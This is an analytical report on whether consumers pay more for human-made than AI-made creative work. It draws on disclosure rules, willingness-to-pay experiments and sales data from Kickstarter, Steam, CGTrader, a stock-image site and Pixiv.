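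Of these measures, Bandcamp's ban is the most closely tied to creators' income. If it works, any album a fan buys there earns money for a human musician. But the ban can't make fans buy albums, and it is hard to enforce. The law firm CMS notes that Bandcamp seems to rely on people to report and review tracks, and that musicians already use AI for routine tasks such as correcting pitch and isolating vocals. Someone has to decide how much of this use counts as a "substantial part".

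Steam allows AI but requires developers to disclose it on a game's page. In January 2026 its owner, Valve, clarified that developers don't have to disclose AI tools that only make their work more efficient, such as coding assistants. In GameDiscoverCo's poll, 56% of players thought developers should disclose those tools too. In the same poll, 44% said they read the disclosures in detail, and another 45% said they glance at them.

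Certificates reverse the approach by marking human work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, launched its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025 and opened it to everyone with a book published in the United States in early 2026. According to Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, an author proceeds as follows:

1. She proves her identity, either when she joins the Guild or through an outside verification service.
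2. She registers the book, which is free for members and costs others $10 per title.
3. She signs a licence agreement promising that people wrote the text, apart from a trifling amount such as spelling corrections.
4. She receives a registration number and may print the mark on the cover. Readers can look the book up in a public database.

The Guild does not check the manuscript. If an author lies, the Guild can sue her for breach of contract and trademark infringement. It compares this arrangement to an ordinary publishing contract, in which the publisher relies on the author's promise that the work is original.

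The certificate is probably better at stopping mass production than at catching one dishonest novelist. Authors may certify only ten titles a year without special permission. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty et al., 2026) describes a romance writer who reportedly published more than 200 AI-assisted novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies. Changing pen names would not let her exceed the limit, because the Guild verifies the person behind them.

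The limits of human authorship are harder to define. When the Authors Guild announced the wider programme, it said that using AI for brainstorming and outlining would not disqualify a book. In its stricter FAQ, the Guild accepts such help only "at a very high level" and says that using AI to develop characters and plot goes against the spirit of the mark, even if the author writes every sentence.

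About 3,000 members certified 5,000 titles during the trial, according to AI CERTs, a training company. That is a tiny fraction of the books on sale, so readers can't assume that an unmarked book is AI-written, and those who bought only certified books would avoid buying from nearly every living author. AI CERTs also reports that Britain's Society of Authors launched a similar logo in March 2026.

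### The difficulty of proving that a person made something

All of these measures require someone to establish how a work was made, which nobody can do with certainty from the finished work alone. The Authors Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text, so it relies on authors' promises.

People are poor at judging whether AI made something. Deezer's poll began with a blind test of three songs, two by AI and one by humans, and 97% of participants failed. If passing meant identifying all three correctly, a coin toss for each song would give a pass one time in eight, so participants did worse than chance, perhaps because they took AI songs for human ones. Under that rule one mistake was enough to fail, so the share of individual songs misjudged could be lower than 97%. People may also be overconfident about text. YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), a poll of 1,147 American citizens,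 found that 40% thought they could tell very or somewhat well whether AI had written something.

Software does better in some cases, but its accuracy varies sharply with how the writer used AI, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). Even a good detector can produce many false accusations when most of the work it checks is human. Suppose a music site receives 10,000 albums, 1,000 of them made by AI, and its detector catches 90% of the AI albums but wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. It will flag 900 AI albums and 180 human ones, so one accusation in six will be false. If the site removes every flagged album, the musicians who made those 180 will lose income from them, even though the policy is meant to protect musicians. If it removes only near-certain cases, it will let more AI albums through.

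Asking creators to declare their use of AI avoids false accusations but rewards dishonesty. If 8% of players refuse any game with a disclosure, a developer who admits to using AI loses sales that a rival who hides it can keep. Only 17% of players polled by GameDiscoverCo believed that developers fully disclose their use of AI in art and sound.

Undeclared AI use is clearest in books. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) uses detection software to estimate that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon and found that books with substantial AI text sold in commercial quantities, though their share of sales was smaller than their share of titles. None of the novels disclosed whether AI had helped to write it. Detectors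 make mistakes, so the exact shares are uncertain, but some readers who object to AI novels have very likely bought one.

A fan who pays a creator she has followed for years has less need of an AI detector. She may have read the writer's work from before generative AI existed, watched the illustrator draw on live video, or heard the band play. This doesn't prove that the latest piece is free of AI, but it is better evidence than a stranger's book cover. Distrust of AI therefore favours creators who already have an audience. A new novelist with no followers, or a songwriter who works behind the scenes, has few ways to earn the same trust.

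## Experiments on what people will pay for human-made work

Researchers can measure how much people value human authorship by showing everyone the same story or picture, telling only some of them that AI made it, and comparing what the groups will pay. The AI label often greatly lowers the amount people say they would pay when the payment is hypothetical, but it makes little or no difference in the clearest experiments with real money.

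### One story, two authors

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, recruited 654 Americans in December 2024 to read a short story that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Everyone first read a short biography of Brown and a note that the story was representative of his writing. The researchers told half of the readers that ChatGPT was the author and let the others assume it was Brown. The story, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, broke off just as he began to answer a student's email.

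To read the ending, participants had to bid part of a 50-cent bonus. The bidding followed the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, which economists use to get honest answers:

1. A reader states the most she would pay for the ending, say 20 cents.
2. A computer draws a price at random.
3. If the price is 12 cents, she pays 12 cents and reads the ending. If it is 30 cents, she keeps her money and doesn't find out what happens.

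A participant's bid determines whether she buys the ending but not what she pays, so she does best by bidding what it is worth to her. Suppose it is worth 20 cents. If she bid 10 cents, she would miss it if the price were 12. If she bid 40 cents, she could have to pay 30. Participants also bid in minutes of typing work, up to six, and chance decided which bid counted.

Readers who thought ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than the other group did on an index of seven qualities, including originality and authenticity. The average rating in the AI group was lower than about 61% of the ratings in the other group. But both groups bid about 18 cents on average, with a difference of only 0.2 cents, and offered almost the same amount of work.

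After the bidding, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. These readers rated the story half a standard deviation lower when they thought it was AI-written, but they bid about the same either way. Nearly two-thirds of them, or 23% of the whole sample, gave the livelihood of human writers as a reason. However, the price came out of the reader's bonus and nothing in the design passed it on to Brown, so someone who wanted to support authors had no reason to bid more for his story.

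The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher bid 4.8 cents more, so a ratings drop of 0.28 standard deviations might lower bids by about 1.3 cents. Abel and Johnson could rule out only a fall in bids of more than 0.18 standard deviations, or two to three cents. Their result is good evidence against a premium of 20% or more for human writing, but not against one of 5%.

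Abel and Johnson point out two other limits. Participants bid in the middle of the story, when they already wanted to know how it ended, whereas people who dislike AI writing might never start a story labeled as AI-written. Participants also bid in private, and some people may pay extra for human work partly so that others can see them do it.

### Prices that nobody has to pay

Experiments on pictures find a much larger effect. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (Horton et al., 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 participants in total. In the last, 527 Americans saw a painting labeled as the work of either a human artist or an AI program. The AI label cut participants' estimates of the painting's value by 62% and of the time it took to make by 77%.

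Participants in these experiments didn't buy anything, and most of their answers were estimates of a painting's worth. In one experiment, they read that a gallery's paintings mostly sold for $150, then said what the gallery should charge for one painting and what they would pay for it if they wanted it. A person can think an AI painting should be cheap because it took little work, or because other buyers will avoid it, and still like it as much as any other. Most participants in the first experiment said they couldn't have told the human and AI pictures apart without the labels.

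Horton and colleagues ran their first two experiments in 2017 and 2018, before Midjourney and DALL-E 2 made AI pictures common. Participants already thought AI-labelled pictures were less expensive, so at least part of the markdown did not come from the later dispute over artists' pay.

Labeling a song as AI-made can lower what people will pay for it, even when they like it. In *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) played human and AI songs to 1,248 German-speaking listeners of pop and electronic dance music. Listeners who were not told which songs were AI-made slightly preferred the AI ones and valued both kinds equally. When the researchers disclosed the use of AI, willingness to pay fell. According to the team's summary, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), pop listeners accounted for most of the fall. In an earlier experiment with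 425 people and only electronic dance music, the label had no effect on how listeners rated the songs. Pop fans may care more than dance music fans about who is singing.

It is unclear from the summary whether listeners had to pay what they offered, so this result may or may not be an exception to the pattern in real-money experiments. The researchers found that listeners offered less for AI songs, which increases a human musician's earnings only if listeners spend the difference on her.

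### Real bids for computer games

A later real-money test with newer AI models also found no premium for human work. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 296 amateurs and 180 people in creative jobs design short computer games. Each designer started from a plain black-and-white game and gave three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, testing the game between rounds. For comparison, an AI model wrote a single instruction for the same agent and never tested the result. The amateurs and another 549 people then used the bidding method described above to offer up to $1 to play a redesigned game instead of the plain one for at least a minute.

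In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. They offered slightly more for the professionals' games than for the amateurs', but still less than for the AI's. Telling buyers who had designed a game barely changed the AI's advantage. Across all the studies, buyers who did not know the designer offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and buyers who knew offered 6.0 cents more, a difference well within chance.

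Buyers did not recognise the AI games without a label. On average, they put the likelihood that a person had designed a game at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones. Buyers who saw labels remembered them correctly for 93% of games, so they had noticed them.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether people would pay more to help the designer. They told some buyers that the human designer would receive the full amount of their bid, and told others that the bid would not affect the designer's pay. This information made no detectable difference to how buyers valued human-made games relative to AI-made ones.

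This is striking because buyers could give designers more at little cost to themselves. Suppose a game is worth 40 cents to a buyer and he bids 50. The designer is certain to get 10 cents more. The buyer loses only if the random price falls between 40 and 50 cents, which happens about one time in ten if all prices are equally likely, and then he overpays by about 5 cents. The higher bid therefore costs him about half a cent on average. Few buyers probably worked this out, but even a vague wish to reward human designers should have raised some bids.

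The result may not apply directly to fans. The "human" games were coded by AI, and a buyer who wants handmade work may see little difference between a person instructing an AI and an AI instructing another AI. The buyers also did not know the designers, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that familiarity might create a preference that a label does not. They are unsure how far their findings extend to music and books, where a few stars earn much of the money.

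A one-minute game is also a trivial purchase. Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) registered a laboratory auction of human and AI artworks, *Valuing AI Art*, using pictures whose origin people could not guess. Their 2025 paper on the results includes the phrase "consumer indifference between human and AI production" in its title.

An expanded team then planned a larger auction for the summer of 2026 with people from across the United Kingdom. According to its plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), each participant receives £12 and bids on ten art prints or ten mugs printed with a haiku, knowing whether people or AI made the designs. Participants bid in groups of four. Only one round counts, and its highest bidder gets the item but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is again to bid what the item is worth to you. The team expected lower bids for AI work, and with about 250 people in each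 experimental group it could detect a difference of roughly 58 pence. Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) announced the resulting working paper in July in *A Silver Lining* (2026) but did not give its findings.

### Clicks on advertisements

Advertisers pay many illustrators, photographers and designers, so the public's reaction to AI-made ads matters to them. *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared ads by human experts with human ads modified by AI and ads created entirely by AI. The fully AI-made ads did better than the experts' ads, but the modified ones did not. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* attributes this to the tight limits AI works within when it alters an existing picture, and says viewers find the result less realistic.

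In a later version of the study, unlabelled AI-made ads drew up to 19% more clicks than the experts' ads. Disclosing the AI reduced clicks by 31.5%, but accounts differ on the baseline. HackerNoon's *Surprising Study Reveals the Right Way to Use Visual AI in Advertising* compares the labelled AI ads with the experts' ads, while Mobilo's *48% of ad buyers think viewers reject AI creative* (2026) compares them with the same AI ads without a label. If an expert's ad gets 1,000 clicks and an unlabelled AI ad gets 1,190, the labelled AI ad gets 685 by HackerNoon's account and about 815 by Mobilo's, fewer than the expert's ad in both cases.

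The exact percentage is less certain than its decimal place implies, because display ads get few clicks. The field test covered 105,999 ad impressions (occasions on which an ad appears) on Google's display network, according to Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*. In a much larger dataset that Exner, Hartmann and colleagues analysed in *AI in disguise*, people clicked on about 0.7% of impressions. At that rate, the whole test would have produced fewer than 800 clicks, spread over several versions of the ad.

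The larger study, which covers 16 billion impressions from more than seven thousand advertisers, had a similar result. In a summary also called *AI in Disguise*, Netzer (2026) describes a comparison of 4,633 "sibling ads", AI and human images that the same advertisers used under identical campaign conditions. The AI images got more clicks, but only if they did not look like AI. Viewers' suspicion that an image is AI therefore seems to have an effect similar to a label's.

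Viewers pay nothing to click an ad, and those who avoid an AI-made one may distrust the product rather than feel loyal to illustrators. A large penalty could still help creators if it led companies to commission human work, but companies can also avoid the penalty by not mentioning AI. Mobilo reports that IAB, a trade body for online advertising, cited the 31.5% figure in August 2026 to support guidelines that no longer call for a label on every AI-made ad.

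### Paying the artist whose style AI copies

Users of image generators often ask for a picture "in the style of" a named artist, who usually gets nothing. Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, tested whether buyers care if the artist is compensated. Their study is the closest experimental test of consumer demand for compensation, although all the products offered were AI-made.

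Wang and colleagues first tested whether artists' names were worth paying for. In a public collection of about 1.5 million different prompts people had written for the image generator Stable Diffusion, 45.7% named an artist. They then made 50,000 pairs of pictures, adding an artist's name to the prompt for one picture in each pair. Software trained on people's choices predicted that viewers would prefer the picture with the name about 51% of the time, a real but very small advantage.

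To put a price on an artist's style, researchers asked 200 people to imagine shopping for a T-shirt. Each person chose 15 times between AI-made designs priced from $9.99 to $19.99, with the option of buying nothing. This method, conjoint analysis, uses people's choices to estimate how much each feature of a product matters to them. The style of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha had a weight of 1.16, while each extra dollar had a weight of -0.15. Dividing the size of the first by that of the second gives the price increase that would cancel out the appeal of Mucha's style, about $7.50.

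| Style named in the instruction | Value added to the T-shirt | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphonse Mucha | $7.52 | Yes |
| Ansel Adams | $3.44 | Yes |
| Shinichiro Watanabe | $2.12 | No |
| Frida Kahlo | -$2.71 | No |

The second experiment added payment to the artist. Another 168 people chose between AI-made pictures for their walls, priced from $14.99 to $49.99. Each picture came with one of four arrangements:

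- the artist received nothing;
- the artist received a flat fee for letting the AI learn the style;
- the artist received a percentage of each sale;
- the AI used no artist's style.

People were more likely to choose a picture if the artist whose style it used received a percentage of each sale, or if it used no artist's style, than if the artist was paid nothing. A flat fee had a positive effect too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate question, 87% agreed that an artist should be fairly compensated if AI uses their style.

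If shoppers behaved as these respondents did, a boycott could work as a threat, because the respondents were willing to buy AI pictures that paid a royalty. But a company could also win them over without paying anyone, by leaving out artists' styles. It would give up some revenue, since an artist's style added an average of $4.67 to what people would pay for a picture.

The result is less encouraging for training licences. A flat fee for learning a style resembles an advance payment for training material, but buyers showed no clear willingness to pay extra for it. They may not see why a past payment should matter to their own purchase, whereas with a royalty their money helps the artist.

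A royalty would also pay nothing to most of the people whose work trained the model, because users never type their names. Fifty names accounted for 53% of the instructions that mentioned an artist, and the most popular included Rembrandt and Caravaggio, who are dead and can't be paid.

Most importantly, nobody in either experiment spent any money. Each offer also stated how the artist would be treated, which shoppers rarely see and which may have prompted participants to give the fair-minded answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers also knew whether a creator would benefit, but they were bidding real money and the knowledge did not change their bids. The two tests differ in that one creator had designed the product and the other had only inspired it, but the designer seems to have the stronger claim.

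### Why the results differ

Whether a study used real money probably explains most of the disagreement. In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made work. A third of Abel and Johnson's readers said so too, moments after bidding the same for either kind. But the sums in the real-money experiments were small and came from money the researchers had provided. A reader who ignores the difference between 18 and 20 cents might still pay $15 for a human novel but no more than $10 for an AI one.

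People judge AI work more harshly when they also see human work, but the comparison affects their opinion of the work more than their estimate of its price. In Horton and colleagues' first experiment, each participant rated both human-labelled and AI-labelled pictures, and gave the AI-labelled ones lower ratings even for colour and complexity. When different people saw different labels, those gaps largely disappeared, but participants still thought the AI-labelled pictures were less expensive. Comparison also isn't enough to make people pay more for human work. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers saw games labelled as human-made and AI-made one after the other, and still offered more for the AI-made games.

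The type of product may also matter. The owner of a print may enjoy telling visitors who made it, whereas nobody sees which ending a person read in an online study. Supporting a creator is often public too, since the creator may thank members by name or give them a badge. The real-money experiments with stories and games left out this social motive, so they may understate what fans would pay.

Finally, AI work has improved. Horton and colleagues chose pictures that people could not tell apart, and Abel and Johnson used a single AI story for both groups, so quality could not affect either comparison as it does in an actual market. By 2026, buyers considered the AI's games better than the human ones, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's first study a human label would have had to add about 10 cents to an amateur's 37-cent game to match the AI's. Zhang and Zhang's model, in which the best human creators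 survive because AI cannot match them, does not describe that market. Human designers in that market would need buyers who cared enough about who made a game to accept a worse one, and the experiment showed no sign of such buyers.

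## Sales and pledges in markets that label AI work

Sales records show how people spend their own money, on larger purchases than those in the label experiments. But AI and human works on the market differ in more than their labels. A game with AI art may sell badly because players object to AI or because the art is ugly, and sales figures alone don't show which.

Published figures cover five sites that label AI work. AI work did badly on the first three sites in the table, but buyers on the stock-image site switched to it. Viewers on Pixiv look at drawings for free, and many illustrators use the site to find paying fans.

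| Site | What people do there | Measure of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | Pledge money towards unfinished products | Money pledged, number of backers |
| Steam | Buy computer games | Number of player reviews |
| CGTrader | Buy 3D models for games, films and buildings | Purchases, revenue |
| A large stock-image site | Download pictures on a subscription | Whether a picture has ever sold |
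| Pixiv | View anime-style drawings | Bookmarks |

### A disclosure rule on Kickstarter

Backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter pledge money towards products that usually do not exist yet. On August 29, 2023, Kickstarter began requiring creators to explain on their project pages whether and how they had used AI. Wang and Liang (2026) used this rule in *How to Disclose?* to estimate how AI disclosure affects funding.

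Wang and Liang studied 35,832 projects that ended in roughly the year before or after the rule. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in funding for projects that involved AI, which the rule affected, with the change for all other projects. This helped them separate the rule's effect from any change in funding that affected all projects. They also adjusted for differences such as the funding goal and the creator's earlier successes.

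An AI project raised an estimated 25% more than a comparable ordinary project before the rule and about 25% less afterwards. If the ordinary project raised $10,000 in both years, the AI project went from about $12,500 to $7,500, a fall of 39.8%. The number of backers fell by 23.9%, and the amount per backer fell by about a fifth. These percentages describe a typical project. The change in total pledges could be quite different, because a few huge campaigns raise much of the money.

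The result depends heavily on which projects count as AI projects. Wang and Liang included any project whose title or description contained one of 132 keywords, which ranged from technical terms such as "computer vision" to the names of AI models such as Claude and Gemini. The group therefore includes both card games with AI illustrations and cameras that recognise faces. It may also include projects unrelated to AI, such as an astrology book that mentions Gemini.

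The keywords matched 97% of the 1,220 projects that disclosed AI use, but most of the projects they matched probably had no disclosure. If the keywords were about as common before the rule as after it, roughly 3,000 projects in the second year counted as AI projects, and only 1,185 of those disclosed AI use. A drop in demand for AI gadgets could then lower the average even if no backer objected to AI art.

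Wang and Liang checked their result with a second sample, which they built from the disclosures themselves:

1. They took the projects that disclosed AI use after the rule and matched each to a similar project from before it.
2. They took projects that disclosed no AI use after the rule and matched those to earlier projects in the same way.
3. They compared the change in the first group with the change in the second.

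The resulting sample had 4,880 projects, half in each group. The falls were larger, at about 63% for money and 47% for backers. This fits the idea that disclosure puts backers off, since every later project in the affected group now had a disclosure.

The matched sample has a different weakness, which is that the earlier projects resembled the later AI projects in their recorded details but may not have used AI themselves. The 63% could therefore partly reflect harm that AI did to the projects, or a tendency of weaker creators to use it. In both samples, the two groups followed similar trends before August 2023. This is evidence against a slow decline already under way, but it doesn't rule out a rush of hasty AI projects that began at about the same time as the rule.

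Among projects that disclosed AI use, backers seem to have cared about how creators used AI and how they explained it. Projects in which AI made most of the output raised about 55% less than those in which it only helped. Projects with clear, detailed disclosures raised about twice as much as those with vague ones, and so did projects whose disclosures sounded personal and honest. Projects with very enthusiastic disclosures raised about 40% less. Creators who write careful disclosures probably also take care over their products, so improving the disclosure alone might not double a project's funding.

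Wang and Liang then ran four online experiments to find out why the wording mattered. They took real Kickstarter disclosures and used ChatGPT to write opposite versions, such as turning a detailed statement into a vague one. In total, 318 Americans each read one version and rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they would be to pledge. The analysis included only the 266 who noticed the intended difference.

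Willingness to pledge averaged 1.9 when AI did most of the work and 4.6 when it did little. Readers thought the creator much less competent when AI did most of the work, and this explained most of the gap. Vague or gushing disclosures made readers suspect "AI washing" (exaggerating what a product's AI can do), and that suspicion lowered their opinion of the creator's competence.

The experiments suggest that backers treat AI use at least partly as a warning about the product. But every participant read some disclosure, so the experiments can't show what would happen without one. Wang and Liang also didn't test whether participants wanted to protect human artists' livelihoods.

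The Kickstarter records also don't show what happened to the money AI projects lost. If backers moved it to human-made projects, the study overstates the loss, because each $100 moved widens the gap between the two groups by $200. Human creators would then have gained, but the study doesn't estimate how much.

### Reviews of games on Steam

Only a game's developer knows how many copies have sold on Steam, so outsiders estimate sales from the number of player reviews. In December 2025, the analytics company Game Oracle published *AI in Games* (Burton, 2025), which used reviews to examine whether AI hurts sales. Burton counted the reviews each game received in its first month, when most sales occur, and left out free games.

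The study covered 9,879 games released between January and October 2025, 17.9% of which had an AI disclosure, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*. Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals* reports that games with a disclosure got around four reviews in their first month, compared with seven for the others. After Burton adjusted for the publisher, the developer's experience and the type of game, games with a disclosure had about 53% fewer reviews.

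*Three years of AI on Steam*, a larger count by the blogger fragwyz, found a similar pattern. It covered all 53,597 games released on Steam between July 2023 and July 2026 and compared games released in the same month. Games with an AI disclosure were 55% as likely as other games to reach 100 reviews, or about 3,000 sales. That ratio had not risen in two years, even though AI tools had improved.

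Both results assume that a review represents the same number of sales whether or not a game used AI. fragwyz assumes about 30 sales per review. Suppose two games each sell 3,000 copies, but buyers of the AI game are less keen to review it and leave one review per 40 sales. The AI game will have 75 reviews to the other's 100, so it will seem to have sold 25% less.

Protests can make a game look more popular in a count of reviews. Vice's *Steam Reviews Have a Serious AI Problem That Needs to Be Fixed* reports that players bombarded the role-playing game *Shrine's Legacy* with negative reviews accusing it of using AI, which its developer denies. The protest also shows that some players will punish a game because they believe it contains AI, whether or not it does.

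Weaker developers may also be more likely to use AI. A solo developer who can't afford an artist has a strong reason to generate the art, and probably can't afford advertising either. That developer's game would get few reviews even if nobody minded AI. Burton's adjustments for publisher and experience partly address this. If inexperience were the main cause, the adjustments would be expected to narrow the gap. They seem to have widened it, although the raw and adjusted figures may not be directly comparable.

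Burton also calculated that, to explain the whole gap, an overlooked factor would have to multiply a developer's odds of using AI by 2.7 and separately cut reviews by 22%. PC Gamer reports this as a high bar, but a small budget might meet both conditions. Two first-time developers without a publisher can look the same in the data even if one has $100,000 to spend and the other has nothing.

The gap is also larger than players' stated objections to AI would explain. In GameDiscoverCo's poll, 31% of players disliked the idea of buying games with an AI disclosure. If all of them stayed away, a game that would have had 100 reviews would still have 69, but Burton's estimate implies about 47. Unless far more players refuse to buy such games than say so, about two-fifths of the gap must have some other cause, such as worse games or less advertising.

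Players can learn little from the disclosure about how much AI a game contains. *My Summer Car*, with estimated sales of 2.5 million, has a disclosure for some AI-generated paintings in a house, according to PC Gamer's *The boffin behind Valve's Steam Labs says the number of Steam releases*. *Android Who Dreams of Stars* also has one, but its developer used AI for the artwork, sound, story and translation, according to PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review*.

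To see whether the amount mattered, fragwyz compared the disclosures of 138 successful AI games with those of 400 failed ones. The failed games' disclosures mentioned AI art more often (72% against 57%), while the successful games' were three times as likely to mention AI voices or translation. The successful games' disclosures were also longer, with a median of 22 words against 13. As on Kickstarter, a fuller explanation may reassure buyers, or it may just come from a more careful developer.

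According to Burton, the penalty was concentrated among games with a good chance of success. For studios he considered good, AI use was associated with a drop of 40% to 60%, while for low-quality games it made no difference. This could mean that players punish AI mainly in games they would otherwise want. It could also be simply that a game that would have received only two reviews anyway doesn't have much room to fall.

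A few games earn nearly all the money on Steam. By fragwyz's rough estimates, the top 1% of games took 94% of revenue, and the median game with any reviews made about $300. If players refuse to buy thousands of unsuccessful AI games, they therefore free up almost no money for human developers. Refusing to buy one hit could free up millions of dollars, but successful AI games are often those that use AI least conspicuously.

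By mid-2026, about a third of new Steam games had an AI disclosure. Such games made up 10% to 27% of sales, depending on the quarter, up from 3% to 6% in 2024. As a group, AI games are selling more because there are so many of them, though they still sell less per game than average.

### AI models on CGTrader

CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) uses actual sales figures from its 3D-model marketplace rather than reviews. Between June 2025 and May 2026, AI models made up about one in six uploads but only 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue. On average, an AI model therefore sold for about 42% of the price of a human-made one.

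However, comparing uploads with purchases exaggerates how much buyers avoided AI. Uploads are new models, while purchases come from the whole catalogue of more than two million, most of it made before the site opened to AI work about a year earlier. CGTrader reports that listings grew by 18.5%. If that figure refers to the whole catalogue, AI models made up less than 3% of it at the end of the year, close to their 2.6% share of purchases. In that case, buyers may have chosen AI models about as often as they came across them and paid much less for them. If the 18.5% refers to growth in new uploads, the AI share of the catalogue is unknown.

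AI's share of purchases also rose during the year, from about 1% to 3.5%. CGTrader attributes the shift mainly to price.

When CGTrader announced the report, it wrote of buyers "refusing to pay for AI-generated models" and declared that human-made work had won. Its chief executive instead attributed buyers' choices to quality, Rogelberg reported. The company's buyer survey fits the chief executive's explanation better. Twenty percent of respondents had tried AI models and found them not good enough, 7% used them only after heavy editing, and 5% said they worked well.

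Buyers of 3D models use them in their own work, so they soon find faults. A model for a 3D printer has to be a closed surface at the right scale, or the print fails. Only about 4% of customers who buy models for printing said AI worked well.

Even a complete boycott of AI-made models would have raised human designers' revenue by less than 3%, assuming every buyer had bought a human-made model at the usual price instead. Over the same year, average prices on the site fell by 9.7% as the number of models for sale grew more than three times as fast as demand. Prices fell most among the lowest-rated models, while the top-rated models' share of revenue hardly changed.

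### A stock-image site where buyers chose AI

The clearest evidence that buyers will switch to labelled AI work comes from one of the largest stock-image sites, which supplies pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. Because of legal risks, the site continued to ban AI in pictures that show real brands.

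In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) used the ban to build a comparison group. They treated each of 1,841 search terms as a small market. AI images could enter the market for pictures of tennis balls, for example, but not the market for pictures of Starbucks. Goldberg and Lam then compared changes in the markets open to AI images with changes in those closed to them.

| Change in markets open to AI | All images | Human-made images |
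|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | -20% |
| Active sellers | +89% | -22% |
| Sales of new images | +48% | -32% |

Buyers got more images, and variety within a market grew by about 6%. New images also differed more from those previously on sale. But variety among human-made images fell slightly as sellers left.

The rise in total sales is less certain than the fall in human sales. Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold but not when, and assumed that any sale happened in the month it appeared. When they instead spread sales over later months, the total rose by only 13%, but human sales still fell by 34%. (The paper quotes a rise of 39% for the first estimate, which is the figure in logarithms before conversion to an ordinary percentage.)

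Sales of human-made pictures fell partly because sellers uploaded fewer of them. A 20% drop in uploads, for example, would reduce sales by 20% even if each picture were as likely to sell as before. But the pictures that did go on sale were also less likely to sell, which is better evidence that customers chose AI images instead. Uploads of human-made pictures had already dropped by about 14% in the six months between the announcement and the arrival of AI images.

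Price can't explain the switch, because customers pay for a monthly subscription with a fixed number of downloads, and every picture costs the same. The seller gets 33% of the price of each download, or about $1 on a $30 plan with ten downloads. A customer who picked an AI image saved nothing and presumably liked it better or found it first. The order of the search results could have influenced that choice, and Goldberg and Lam did not know exactly how the site ranks pictures.

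The fixed price also kept human sellers from charging more to customers who valued their work. Sales became less evenly divided among the sellers who remained. Goldberg and Lam measured this with a standard concentration index, which runs from near zero for many small sellers to 10,000 for a single seller. The index for human-made images rose by 539 points, compared with an average of 1,400. A photographer who stayed might have done well, but fewer photographers shared the money.

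The number of human sellers fell less in markets for pictures of people, perhaps because the site requires a signed release from anyone who appears in a picture, which is awkward to provide for an AI-generated face. Yet sales of human-made pictures fell by about as much in these markets as in others. Those sales fell more in large markets (38%) than in small ones (23%), although AI images entered the small ones faster.

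The comparison group is imperfect. Before the policy, 82% of new pictures sold in the branded markets but only 24% did in the others, so the two may have responded differently to other events. Sellers who stopped offering pictures of tennis balls may also have switched to pictures of Starbucks, which would exaggerate the gap. Goldberg and Lam got broadly similar results when they chose the comparison markets in other ways.

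### Pixiv and illustrators' paid pages

Pixiv is a Japanese site where artists post anime and manga drawings that anyone can view for free. Artists can earn money by sending viewers to a paid membership page, such as Patreon or Pixiv's own Fanbox, by taking paid requests, or by selling printed books. The free drawings serve as advertising, so an artist who loses viewers on Pixiv could eventually lose paying fans.

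On October 3, 2022, the company behind NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at anime-style art and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-made, but only 4% of new comics were, because the software could not keep a character looking the same from one panel to the next. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compared illustrators with comic artists before and after the release. About 99.5% of the artists already on the site did not adopt AI as their main tool.

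Illustrators posted about 10% fewer drawings than they would have if they had followed the same trend as comic artists. Viewers bookmark drawings they like, and new bookmarks per illustration fell by between 28.5% and 32.4%. The drop was largest for drawings based on game or cartoon series that attracted many AI images, which suggests that direct competition from AI was at least part of the cause.

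Viewers still bookmarked AI images on Pixiv, even though the site labels them. In their first three months online, AI illustrations averaged 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for human ones. Bookmarks are free, so these figures are weak evidence of what viewers would buy. An AI user typically posted about ten times as many drawings a month as a human illustrator, so together these newcomers could take a lot of attention even if each drawing was slightly less popular.

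The evidence on paid pages is indirect. Kim and colleagues classed artists as commercial if more than half of their posts linked to a site such as Patreon or a bookshop. Among illustrators, 2.3% met this test. Uploads by these illustrators fell by 14.3% relative to comic artists with similar links, compared with 9.4% for other illustrators.

The larger figure may overstate the decline in commercial illustrators' uploads because it compares them with comic artists with commercial links, who posted about 12% more after the release than other comic artists did. Measured against those other comic artists, commercial illustrators' uploads fell by only about 4%. The illustrators may also have moved some drawings from the free site to their paid pages, which would reduce uploads without any loss of income.

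Kim and colleagues had no data on what the artists earned, but a rough example shows how a loss of attention could reduce their income. Suppose an illustrator's drawings get 1,000 new bookmarks a month, and one in a hundred of those viewers joins her $5 membership, giving her ten new members a month. If bookmarks fall by 30%, she gains seven. Her income would not drop at once if her existing members stayed, but it would grow more slowly and might shrink as members left.

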